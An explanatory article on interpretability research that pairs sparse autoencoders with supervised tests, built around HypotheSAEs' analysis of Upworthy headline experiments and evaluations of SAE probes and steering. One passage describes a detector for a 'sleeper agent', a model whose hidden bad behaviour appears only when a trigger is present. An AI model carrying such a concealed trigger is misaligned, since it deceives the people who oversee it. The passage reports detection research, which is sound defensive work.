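# Discovering concepts without labels and testing them with supervision in interpretability research

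## What do discovery methods and supervised tests each get wrong on their own?

Interpretability research tries to explain what machine learning models have learned and how they produce their outputs. Much of this work looks for concepts, which are properties of a text that a person can state in words, such as "mentions a politician", and judge present or absent. Researchers look for concepts in text datasets to learn which properties are associated with an outcome, and inside language models to learn what a model represents while it produces an answer. Supervised methods start from a concept that somebody has chosen and labelled, while unsupervised methods find patterns in unlabelled data that somebody then has to interpret. Several research groups now combine the two, using an unsupervised method to propose concepts and a supervised test to check them.

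Between 2013 and 2015 the website Upworthy tested which headlines got more clicks by running tens of thousands of experiments that showed different visitors different headlines for the same story. Researchers later obtained the records. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) tested a concept they had chosen in advance, predicting that negative words raise the click rate. They counted these words with a fixed dictionary and ran the analysis on records they received only after reviewers had accepted the plan. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. They also predicted that fear words would raise clicks, but fear words lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, later reported that 22% of the experiments may not have assigned visitors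 at random, but the negative-word result barely changed when Robertson and colleagues left those experiments out.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, analyzed the same records without choosing a concept in advance. Their system, HypotheSAEs, lists properties of the headlines and keeps those that correlate with clicks. It found that headlines that mention being surprised or shocked drew more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader drew fewer. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the difference between the two studies as one between known and unknown concepts. They use "unknown" in a limited sense, since a researcher can be familiar with surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

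### Terms

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An embedding is a similar list for a whole text; HypotheSAEs works with embeddings of 1,536 numbers. A single number in either list rarely stands for a single concept, because one unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things.

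A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct an activation list or an embedding using a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. The idea is that a whole dataset spans very many concepts while any one sentence contains few, so the network can reconstruct its inputs best if each unit represents one concept. The units are called latents, or features, and each has a numerical activation for each text or token. The training uses no concept labels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, describes the hope that sparsity alone will produce interpretable units. Clustering is a simpler unsupervised method that groups texts with similar embeddings. Neither method names the concepts it finds. A person, or more often a language model, reads the texts that activate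 a latent and describes what they share. This step is called automatic labelling when a language model does it.

The basic supervised tool is the probe, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's internal activations. Training a probe requires a label for every example. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction in the space of activations. An intervention changes the activations to see whether the output changes. The two most common kinds are steering, which adds a direction, and ablation, which removes one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues ablated a latent that responds to apostrophes, and the score for "s" as the next token fell most, as expected if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's".

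Held-out data are examples that researchers set aside before the search and use only for testing. The data they search are called the discovery set.

### Errors of supervised methods

A supervised method can test only concepts that somebody has labelled. Robertson and colleagues could study negative words and a handful of emotions because dictionaries of those words already existed. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer list on the same archive, drawn from earlier literature and a pilot sample, which covered emotion, length, readability, articles and pronouns. Neither list had an entry for the promise of a photograph, one of the patterns that Movva and colleagues found, so neither study could test whether it draws clicks.

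Probing studies have the same limit, because the range of concepts they can cover depends on the labels available. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for twelve concepts in two Pythia language models. Seven of the concepts came from existing corpora annotated for things like part of speech and named entities, and the other five were statistics about how often tokens occur alone or together. These are reasonable choices for a study of how linguistic knowledge develops.

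A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe can score well by memorising a label for each word, even if the activations encode nothing about grammar beyond the word's identity. Wang and colleagues guard against this with a control task, a method from Hewitt and Liang. They give each word a random label, train another probe on those labels, and subtract its score from the score on the real task. The difference is the part of the score that memorising words cannot explain. This controls only for word identity, but labels in real datasets also correlate with topic, length, tone and source, and each would need its own control.

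A high score can mean little, as a case described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and took the difference between the average activations for the two versions. Projecting new prompts onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered ones almost perfectly, with a score above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. The question did not have to relate to the hidden behaviour for this to work. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two sorts of prompt lying so far apart inside the model that many directions would separate them. The detector works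 well as an alarm, but its accuracy is poor evidence that the direction represents danger or any other particular concept.

A concept can be decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it accurately from the activations, even if the model doesn't use it. Activations carry forward a lot of information from the input, and later layers may use only some of it, but a probe can pick up the rest. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts standard probing as a fairly low-confidence technique. Wang and colleagues describe a direct check, proposed by Elazar and colleagues, that uses a probe to find a direction, removes that direction from the activations, and measures how far the model's performance drops. If performance doesn't drop, the model wasn't relying on that direction for the task, however accurate the probe was.

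Wang and colleagues followed two models through training and measured both the probe scores and how strongly each model's prediction error responded to small changes along each concept's directions. For several concepts, the probe score rose to a plateau, while the sensitivity rose to a peak and then fell. This sensitivity is not quite the same as use, but the result means that how much a concept matters to the model's predictions can change while its probe score stays steady.

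Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter only has to detect something, so it can rely on a correlate as long as the correlation holds. But it is a mistake to treat a probe's accuracy as an explanation.

### Errors of unsupervised methods

Peng and colleagues' examples of latents from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress include tax cuts for the wealthy, the national debt, North Dakota, and people named Katie or Kathryn. All four presumably reflect real regularities in the speeches, but SAE training uses no outcome variable, so it doesn't show which of them are related to political party.

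The difficulty is greater inside a language model, since a pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the randomized models, had a language model describe a sample of latents, and checked whether a language model could use the descriptions to tell which tokens activate each latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well as those from properly trained models. The usual score did not capture that latents from the randomized models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description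 like "the word 'however'" can be accurate and easy to check but uninformative about what training did to the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. Their restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well individual latents picked out labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and did as well on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). One of the three restricted designs kept each latent's direction near its random starting point, but the stated limit still let it turn by about 37 degrees. That leaves room to learn something, so the comparison is not with pure noise throughout. Even so, if an SAE can score almost as well with its directions tied to random ones, a high score is weak evidence that it has found the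 units the model uses.

Names are a separate source of error, because researchers name a pattern only once a method has found it, and the name may not fit. In a side analysis, Robertson and colleagues used a topic model (an unsupervised method that groups similar texts) to sort headlines under labels such as "Entertainment" and "Parenting & School". Ten people who were asked to match headlines to the labels agreed with the model 51.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The labels carried some information, but a reader who relied on them would often have been wrong about what was in a group.

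Automatic labelling of SAE latents has the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues scored each description by using it to predict the latent's activation on other text and correlating the predictions with the actual activations. They reported results for the first five latents in one dictionary, where the order is arbitrary. The highest score was 0.57, for a latent that responds to the number 5 and, weakly, to names. The plausible-sounding description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11 for another latent.

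Those five can be compared with the apostrophe latent, which Cunningham and colleagues said they chose as a case study because it seemed to have a single clear meaning. Choosing such examples is common and makes sense as illustration, but an SAE gives the analyst a great many latents to choose from. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the model Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents each. If one latent in a thousand looked meaningful by luck, there would be more than seventy to show, and a reader who sees only the best handful cannot tell what the rest are like. An analyst who picks latents for their correlation with an outcome, and then cites that same correlation as evidence, is using the same data twice, which makes chance patterns look real.

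### The five-step workflow

The two families have different weaknesses, which is the reason to combine them. Researchers can use an SAE to find a candidate concept that nobody had thought to label. Peng and colleagues argue that once the concept has a name, the latent is no longer needed, because a human or machine annotator can label texts for the concept directly and anyone can check whether it predicts the outcome. Barez and colleagues similarly treat SAE latents that appear in a fine-tuned model but not in the original as hypotheses until a further test supports them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also describes its framework as generating and testing many hypotheses.

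Research groups divide the work differently, but it comes down to five steps.

1. Generate. An unsupervised method runs over the discovery set and returns candidate patterns. This is meant to remove the limit to concepts that somebody has already labelled.
2. Select. A rule keeps the few candidates that go with the outcome, or with the model behaviour under study. This should discard patterns that are real but irrelevant, and it takes part of the choice away from the analyst's eye for a good example.
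3. Name. A person or a language model puts each surviving candidate into words, and a check of fidelity measures how closely the presence of the named concept matches the activation of the latent. The step is aimed at names that sound right and fit badly. It also fixes the claim before anyone sees the test result.
4. Test. On a text dataset, an annotator marks the held-out texts for the named concept and the researcher measures its relation to the outcome, which should expose patterns that arose by chance. Inside a model, an intervention asks whether the output depends on the feature, which a probe cannot establish.
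5. Report. The researcher publishes every candidate that went into the test, failures included, so that readers can judge the successes against the number of attempts.

No step specifically addresses one of the errors listed for supervised tests, which is that a concept can pass because it is correlated with the real cause. Suppose that Upworthy's editors tended to mention a video in headlines about surprise, and that readers wanted the video. The held-out headlines come from the same editors, so they would have the same pattern, and "surprise" would pass the test.

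## How does a sparse autoencoder turn a text dataset into testable hypotheses?

HypotheSAEs, the system that Movva and colleagues ran on the Upworthy headlines, takes texts with an outcome for each and returns a list of concepts in plain English. For each concept, it estimates how the outcome differs between texts that contain it and texts that don't. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* lists HypotheSAEs among several recent uses of SAEs to generate hypotheses in social science. Xu, Liu and Ai call it the current state of the art in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026).

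The system is designed largely to limit the number of language model queries. Checking whether a text contains a concept takes one query, so checking hundreds of possible concepts against thousands of headlines would take millions. An SAE computes the activations of all its latents for a headline in a single pass that takes little compute. The system therefore searches among the latents, and uses a language model only to name the twenty most promising ones and to test the names.

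### The headline pairs

Each Upworthy experiment compared several "packages", each with a headline and an image (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021, *The Upworthy Research Archive*). Movva and colleagues first dropped about 28,000 rows from June 2013 to January 2014, when random assignment was doubtful. Matias suspects a caching problem and discourages researchers from using those records to study cause and effect.

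This left 14,128 experiments with at least two headlines. From each one, Movva's team kept the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates, shuffled the two, and set the task of predicting which had the higher rate. They used about 8,800 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation (choosing settings), and held out 4,400 for the final test. No headline appeared in both the training and the held-out pairs.

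Both headlines in a pair lead to the same article, so the article's subject can't explain why one of them won, as it could if headlines were compared across the site. But the outcome is only a win or a loss, which leaves out how many more clicks the winner got. The best and worst headlines in an experiment also probably differ more than two typical ones would. Grouping headlines by experiment doesn't hold the image fixed either, so if the two packages had different pictures, some of the wins may have come from the picture.

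### From a headline to a list of latents

An embedding model from OpenAI turns each headline into an embedding, written e. The SAE then applies two equations. The encoder computes the latent activations z:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

The decoder uses them to build an approximation of the embedding, written ê:

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts b_pre, which begins training as a kind of average embedding, leaving how this headline differs from a typical one. It then multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each latent, to give every latent a score. A latent's score is high when the headline's embedding points in that latent's direction, and b_enc shifts each score up or down. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The output z is a list of M numbers, one for each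 of the SAE's M latents, with at most k of them above zero.

Each latent has a column in the decoder matrix W_dec, a list of numbers as long as the embedding. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, then sums the results and the constant vector b_dec to get ê, an approximation of the real embedding e. Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to minimize ‖e − ê‖², the squared distance between the two.

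With k set to 8, the SAE must reconstruct each headline from at most eight latents. A latent outside the top k for every headline gets no training signal, so it never improves. Movva's team added a second term to the training objective that trains these "dead" latents, defined as those idle for 256 steps in a row, to reconstruct whatever the active ones left out.

M and k control how specific the latents are. Movva and colleagues give a hypothetical example from restaurant reviews. An SAE with 16 latents (M = 16) and k = 4 might have a single latent for mentions of price. Doubling M to 32 might split it into separate latents for high and low prices. Doubling k as well might add niche latents, such as one for the number of exclamation marks. Larger values also make redundant or uninterpretable latents more likely.

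For the headlines, the researchers trained two SAEs, one with M = 256 and k = 8 and a coarser one with M = 32 and k = 4, and pooled the 288 latents. They used 1,024 latents for 200,000 Yelp reviews and 4,096 for 114,000 excerpts from speeches in Congress. They chose these sizes by trying different powers of two and checking how well a small set of selected latents predicted the outcome on the validation data. The researchers therefore don't use clicks to train an SAE, but they do use them when choosing which SAE to keep. This makes the validation pairs part of the discovery set, even though nobody searches them for concepts directly.

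*HypotheSAEs*, the documentation for Movva, Peng and colleagues' software, gives rules of thumb of 64 latents for about a thousand texts, 256 for ten thousand and 1,024 for a hundred thousand. It also suggests first checking whether a simple regression on the embeddings can predict the outcome on held-out texts. If the regression can't predict it at all, the method will probably find nothing.

### Selecting twenty latents

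Nothing so far shows which of the 288 latents relate to clicks. For each latent, Movva and colleagues subtract its activation on headline B from its activation on headline A. A latent that activates equally on both headlines, perhaps because both mention the subject of the article, gets a difference of zero and can't help predict the winner.

They then fit a Lasso, a form of regression that drops most of its inputs. For a numerical outcome, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

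(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where N is the number of texts, y is the list of outcomes, and Z is the table of latent activations, with a row for each text and a column for each latent. The left-hand term measures how badly the regression predicts the outcome. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. Under this penalty, a latent keeps a coefficient above or below zero only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for it. For an outcome with two values, such as winning or losing a pair, the usual error measure for classification replaces the squared error. Raising λ removes more latents, so the researchers search for a value that leaves exactly twenty.

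A simpler method is to rank the latents by their correlation with the outcome and take the top twenty. Movva and colleagues recommend this in the documentation as a quick default. But if five latents respond to nearly the same headlines, all five can be selected. A Lasso tends to keep one or two of them, because the others would add little to the prediction and still incur the penalty.

The SAE is trained before selection starts, so a researcher can change the selection rule without changing anything else. Xu and colleagues do this to deal with a known confound. They cite an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party, mostly because public land is unevenly spread across the states rather than because the parties disagree about parks. One of their rules subtracts the group average, such as the average for a state or policy area, from each activation and outcome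 so that only differences within groups count. It also gives small groups extra weight. In tests on artificial datasets with known right answers, the concepts found with this rule matched those answers with a score of 0.53 when the relevant group was rarest, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary Lasso (1 would be a perfect match).

That rule assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. For cases where the direction flips, Xu and colleagues add the product of each latent and each grouping variable to the Lasso, so a latent can matter in one group but not in another. Both methods work only on confounds that the researcher has recorded. Neither would separate the effect of surprise from that of video in the Upworthy headlines unless someone had marked which headlines mention a video.

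### Putting a latent into words

Movva and colleagues next label the latents automatically. They show OpenAI's GPT-4o ten headlines that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a feature that the first ten have and the others lack. They ask for the feature to be concrete and as specific as possible while still true of all of the first ten. For example, if every text mentions a golden retriever or a Labrador, the right answer is "mentions retriever dogs", since "mentions dogs" is too broad and "mentions Golden retrievers" is too narrow.

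The paper illustrates this with the latent for surprise. One strongly activating headline, about people who went to rescue an injured dog, ends "What They Found Was A Big Surprise". A weakly activating one is "The Cable Package You Chose To Use Might All Be An Elaborate Illusion". GPT-4o labeled the latent "mentions being surprised or shocked". The cable headline is a useful contrast because it is close to the concept. It suggests that something isn't what it seemed, but it doesn't mention anyone being surprised. If the contrast were ten headlines that don't activate the latent at all, the two groups would be easier to tell apart, and a vaguer label could be enough to separate them.

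How strongly a text must activate a latent to be used as an example is a matter of judgment. For Yelp and Congress, Movva and colleagues drew examples from the top tenth of the texts that activate the latent. On a smaller set of Wikipedia articles, the top tenth produced labels that were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that responded to European leaders in general, so they used the top fifth there and for the headlines. They note that what counts as too specific depends on what the researcher needs. The same SAE can therefore yield a broader or narrower hypothesis depending on this cutoff, which is unrelated to clicks.

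GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run, so they ask it to label each latent three times, with a fresh sample of texts each time. To choose among the three labels, they have a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, read 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts and mark whether each fits the label. The fidelity score is the F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of strongly activating texts that fit the label) and precision (the share of texts fitting the label that are strongly activating), so a label scores well only if both are high. The label with the highest F1 becomes the hypothesis. Across the 60 latents they selected from the headlines, Yelp and Congress datasets, the mean F1 was 0.84.

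### Testing the labels on held-out headlines

The remaining steps do not use the SAE. GPT-4o-mini checks every held-out headline for each of the twenty concepts, one headline and one concept at a time. It answers yes or no, with instructions to answer no when in doubt.

Testing the hypotheses accounts for most of the cost. Movva and colleagues put the cost of generating hypotheses from 20,000 Yelp reviews at about $0.40, and the cost of testing 20 of those hypotheses on 2,000 other reviews at $3.50, because the test requires 40,000 separate judgments.

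The simplest summary of the result is the separation score, the average outcome for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. For the headlines, the outcome is whether a headline won its pair, so a score of 0.16 means roughly that headlines with the concept won 16 percentage points more often. It doesn't mean that they got 16% more clicks. These are nine of the concepts that passed the test, in slightly shortened form:

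| Concept | Separation score |
|---|---|
| mentions photographs or images | +0.26 |
| mentions situations that cause discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 |
| refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| mentions a video | +0.13 |
| mentions a surprising or unexpected outcome | +0.13 |
| mentions politicians or political topics | −0.10 |
| asks the reader a question | −0.12 |
| mentions environmental issues | −0.15 |
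| mentions actions that benefit a community | −0.16 |

A concept can have a large separation score but contribute little to prediction. Mentioning images has the highest score, but knowing only whether a headline mentions them barely helps to pick the winner. Its AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.51, as one would expect if few headlines mention images. Discomfort has a smaller separation score but an AUC of 0.58. All twenty concepts together reach 0.69.

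Movva and colleagues test the candidates by putting all twenty yes-or-no answers into one regression that predicts the outcome and checking whether each concept's coefficient is statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, one of the twenty concepts would pass by luck on average even if none were related to clicks. They therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The resulting threshold, 0.05/20 = 0.0025, keeps the chance of even one concept passing by luck at 5% or less. Fifteen of the twenty headline concepts met it, as did fifteen of twenty on Yelp and fifteen of twenty on Congress. The current software's default threshold is looser than the published one, at 0.1 divided by the number of hypotheses.

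Some of the five failed hypotheses may have been patterns that appeared in the discovery set by luck. But a concept can also fail when it is related to clicks, because the joint regression tests whether it helps to predict the winner once the other nineteen concepts are accounted for. If "mentions a surprise" and "mentions something unexpected" applied to almost exactly the same headlines, the regression could not separate their effects, and both could fail. Two concepts much like these did both pass, so their headlines must differ enough for the regression to separate them. The published tables list only the hypotheses that passed, so readers cannot check whether the five failures were redundant, false, or real but too weak to detect with 4,400 pairs.

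Conversely, in the Congress data, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" passed the joint test with a separation score of only 0.01. Speeches that mention growth were hardly more likely to come from Republicans than other speeches were, and the relation appeared only after the regression accounted for the other concepts. The significant result therefore doesn't mean that Republicans talk about growth noticeably more. The software helps by reporting separate p-values for the separation score and the regression coefficient.

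A hypothesis can also pass without being interesting. Movva and colleagues asked three social scientists outside their team to rate the 30 hypotheses that had passed on the headlines and Congress datasets. By majority vote, the raters found 29 clear enough to apply to new texts and 24 helpful, meaning they would want to explore the idea further if they were studying the data.

### Why a predictive latent should give a predictive concept

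The Lasso selects latents, but the final test is on concepts stated in words, and a label may not predict as well as its latent. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the difference in predictive power between label and latent in their Proposition 3.1.

Let Z be 1 if the latent fires on a text, meaning that its activation exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Let Ẑ be 1 if the text contains the named concept and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. S(Z) is the separation score of the latent and S(Ẑ) that of the concept, both without their signs. Then

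|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ(Ẑ, Z)

where

δ(Ẑ, Z) = (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

Here recall is the share of texts firing the latent that contain the concept, and precision is the share of texts containing the concept that fire the latent. The denominator is either the share of texts without the concept or the share that don't fire the latent, whichever is smaller. Most latents and concepts are rare, so the denominator is usually close to 1 and δ is only slightly above the larger of the two error rates.

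For example, if a latent fires on 600 of 10,000 headlines, Pr[Z = 0] is 0.94. If the label fits 480 of those 600, its recall is 0.8, and if it also fits about 53 headlines on which the latent doesn't fire, its precision is 0.9. The 600 headlines that fire the latent and the 533 that have the concept share 480, so a fifth of the first group and about a tenth of the second fall outside the overlap. Because Y lies between 0 and 1, the average of Y can differ between the two groups by at most the larger of these shares, 0.2.

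The separation score also depends on the remaining texts, the 9,400 on which the latent doesn't fire and the 9,467 without the concept. At most 120 texts in either group are missing from the other, which can move the average by about 0.013. Adding this to the limit of 0.2 for the "present" groups gives 0.213, which matches the formula's 0.2/0.94 ≈ 0.21. In general, if m is the larger error rate and p the denominator of δ, the averages of the "present" groups differ by at most m and those of the "absent" groups by at most m(1 − p)/p, which add up to m/p.

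Suppose the latent has a separation score of 0.16. The concept's score is then at least 0.16 − 0.21 = −0.05, which guarantees nothing because S can't be negative. The concept's score can in fact fall almost to zero, even with a label that most people would call good. Suppose headlines that activate the latent win 66% of the time and the rest win 50%. If the 120 headlines that the label misses were all winners, the 480 it catches would have won only 57.5% of the time. If the 53 it wrongly includes were also all losers, headlines with the concept would win about 52% of the time and headlines without it about 51%.

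In practice, the errors are unlikely to correlate so strongly with the outcome. If the missed headlines win as often as the others that fire the latent, and the wrongly included ones win as often as the background, the separation falls only from 0.16 to 0.14. The proposition covers the worst case, which is severe for effects as small as those in the headline data. For a latent with a separation of 0.16 and a denominator of 0.94, precision and recall would both have to exceed 0.85 to guarantee any separation in its concept.

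The bound is much more informative for larger effects. Yelp ratings run from one to five stars, so a latent that separates reviews by 2.3 stars has a score of about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same δ of 0.21, its concept would have to separate reviews by at least 1.4 stars. Because the proof uses signed differences, the concept's effect would also have to be in the same direction as the latent's in a case like this.

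A researcher also can't simply put the measured fidelity into δ. The formula needs precision and recall over the whole dataset, but the 200 texts behind the F1 score all activate the latent to some degree. The score therefore leaves out texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent at all. If the label in the example above also fitted 5% of the 9,400 other headlines, there would be 470 false matches against 480 correct ones, and precision would drop to about half.

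The proposition also takes S(Z) as given. If a latent separates the discovery set partly by chance, a faithful label will too, and only the held-out headlines can show this. The proposition does justify the order of the steps, since it shows that looking for a predictive latent and then for a faithful label is a sound way to look for a predictive concept. It also shows that a concept can predict poorly because the latent was weak or because the label was poor.

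### How much the label matters

In an experiment on Yelp reviews, Movva and colleagues kept the latents fixed and changed only their labels, to measure the labels' effect. They took the twenty latents the Lasso had selected and had GPT-4o write ten labels for each, using different example texts each time. They scored every label for fidelity and made two sets of twenty hypotheses, one with the best label for each latent and one with the worst. GPT-4o-mini then marked 10,000 held-out reviews for every concept in both sets.

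The median F1 was 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. A score of 0.53 is poor, because a label that fitted all 200 texts would get 0.67. A label that scores 0.53 misses more than two-fifths of the strongly activating texts, unless it fits more of the weakly activating texts than the strongly activating ones. In a joint regression, the best set of labels explained 76% of the variation in star ratings (R²) and the worst set explained 61%. For 17 of the 20 latents, the more faithful label was also the better predictor when used alone.

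The wording of a latent's label can greatly affect the result. The best label for one latent, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", had an F1 of 0.79 and by itself explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst label for the same latent, which was about the restaurant or its management trying to respond to a problem or complaint, explained only 0.3%, and the relation was not statistically significant. Presumably some customers who wrote about the restaurant's response were pleased with it and others were not, so their ratings cancelled out. A researcher who had only the vaguer label would have tested it properly on held-out data and concluded that the latent had not produced a useful hypothesis.

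The experiment compares the best of ten labels with the worst of ten, which exaggerates the benefit to a user because the method normally picks the best of three. On the hundred most predictive Yelp latents, taking a single label without any check lowered the average F1 by 0.04 compared with the best of three, and taking the best of five raised it by only 0.01. On Congress, the one dataset where Movva's team ran the whole method without the check, 14 of the 20 hypotheses passed instead of 15, and the AUC stayed at 0.70. GPT-4o's first label was usually good enough. The check costs about a dollar and is mainly useful for catching the occasional bad label on a good latent.

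## Are sparse autoencoders better at proposing hypotheses than the alternatives?

Fifteen of the twenty hypotheses that HypotheSAEs produced from the Upworthy headlines passed a held-out test, but a simpler method might have done as well. In early 2025, within a few weeks of Movva and colleagues releasing the system, two other groups reported that SAEs did worse than simple methods at two of their most common uses.

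### Detecting and steering known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no label to predict, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran the texts through the model Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on its activations at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually the top 16 or 128, and fitted a regression to those alone. The baselines, which included ordinary logistic regression, used the activations directly.

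Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe on each dataset and keeps whichever scores best on validation data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve this researcher's test scores. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. They had hoped that SAEs would help when data were scarce or messy, because a probe should need less training if a latent already matches the concept. But they found no average improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

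SAE probes also often generalized worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't activate on the French phrase at all.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The best detector was a direction computed by subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Its mean AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for a classifier that only counts words and 0.70 for SAE latents. For steering, a language model judged whether each output expressed the concept, followed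 the user's instruction and read fluently, giving a combined score of at most 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA scored 0.62, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.17.

Part of the gap in detection came from the labels. Wu and colleagues tested each latent on the concept in its Neuronpedia label, so a latent with an inaccurate label scored lower because it was tested on a concept it didn't represent. When they instead used their labelled texts to choose the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score didn't improve.

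Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better steering by labeling latents differently. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to tags by how well each latent's activity predicted the tag. On several forums, steering with the matched latents came close to LoRA's score in the AxBench results, though prompting was still better. But they tested only the best matches. So some latents steer well once they have a good label, but a developer may find no latent that matches the particular concept they want to steer.

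Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team responded to the two 2025 evaluations by giving SAE research a lower priority, according to Peng and colleagues.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to tasks like detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, and not to hypothesis generation, where the researcher supplies data and wants to find a concept.

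SAEs may do worse when the concept is known because they only approximate the activations, so a probe on an SAE's latents has less information than a probe on the activations themselves. Prompting may steer well because developers train language models to follow instructions, and bringing in a topic is an easy instruction. But a probe can't list the concepts that might predict an outcome such as clicks. There are too many possible concepts to test one by one, and an SAE reduces them to a few hundred or a few thousand fairly specific ones, which a researcher can then rank by how well they predict the outcome.

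They also argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a detector built on it misses them too, but an annotator who marks every headline for surprise can still catch them.

This works for a noisy latent, but not for a concept that the SAE has lost altogether. Movva and colleagues measured how much predictive power is lost at each step of their method. On the headlines, the largest loss came at the first step: a regression on all 288 latents had an AUC 0.08 lower than a regression on the original embeddings. The method could not turn any of the click-predicting information lost at this step into a hypothesis. On the speeches in Congress, the same step lost no predictive power.

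Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic, so success at discovery gives them no reason to put more effort into SAEs. Peng and colleagues answer that many questions in several fields concern unknown concepts, such as which symptoms in medical records predict a patient's outcome. Others may think the distinction is too sharp, because SAEs could also prove useful for known concepts. Peng and colleagues don't dispute this and cite newer work with better results, and Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment is another example.

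The case for SAEs depends heavily on whether other methods can find unknown concepts just as well, which neither objection addresses. HypotheSAEs, one of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite, also has Peng and Movva as its first two authors, so evidence from other groups is especially useful.

### Finding faults in labelled datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues provide some of that evidence. Besides their main evaluation, they looked for faults in two of their datasets. This was a discovery task because they didn't know beforehand what the faults were.

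In one dataset, the task is to tell texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to check how the texts ended. The AI texts ended more often in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe on the last token could score well without learning anything about how AI writes. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens it scored highest were also punctuation, so the probe would have revealed the same problem.

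The other dataset, CoLA, contains English sentences that linguists have labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. To check, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences. The majority disagreed with 25% of the labels, whereas CoLA's creators had found that native speakers disagreed with 13%. Logistic regression also flagged sentences labelled as grammatical, and most of these were ungrammatical.

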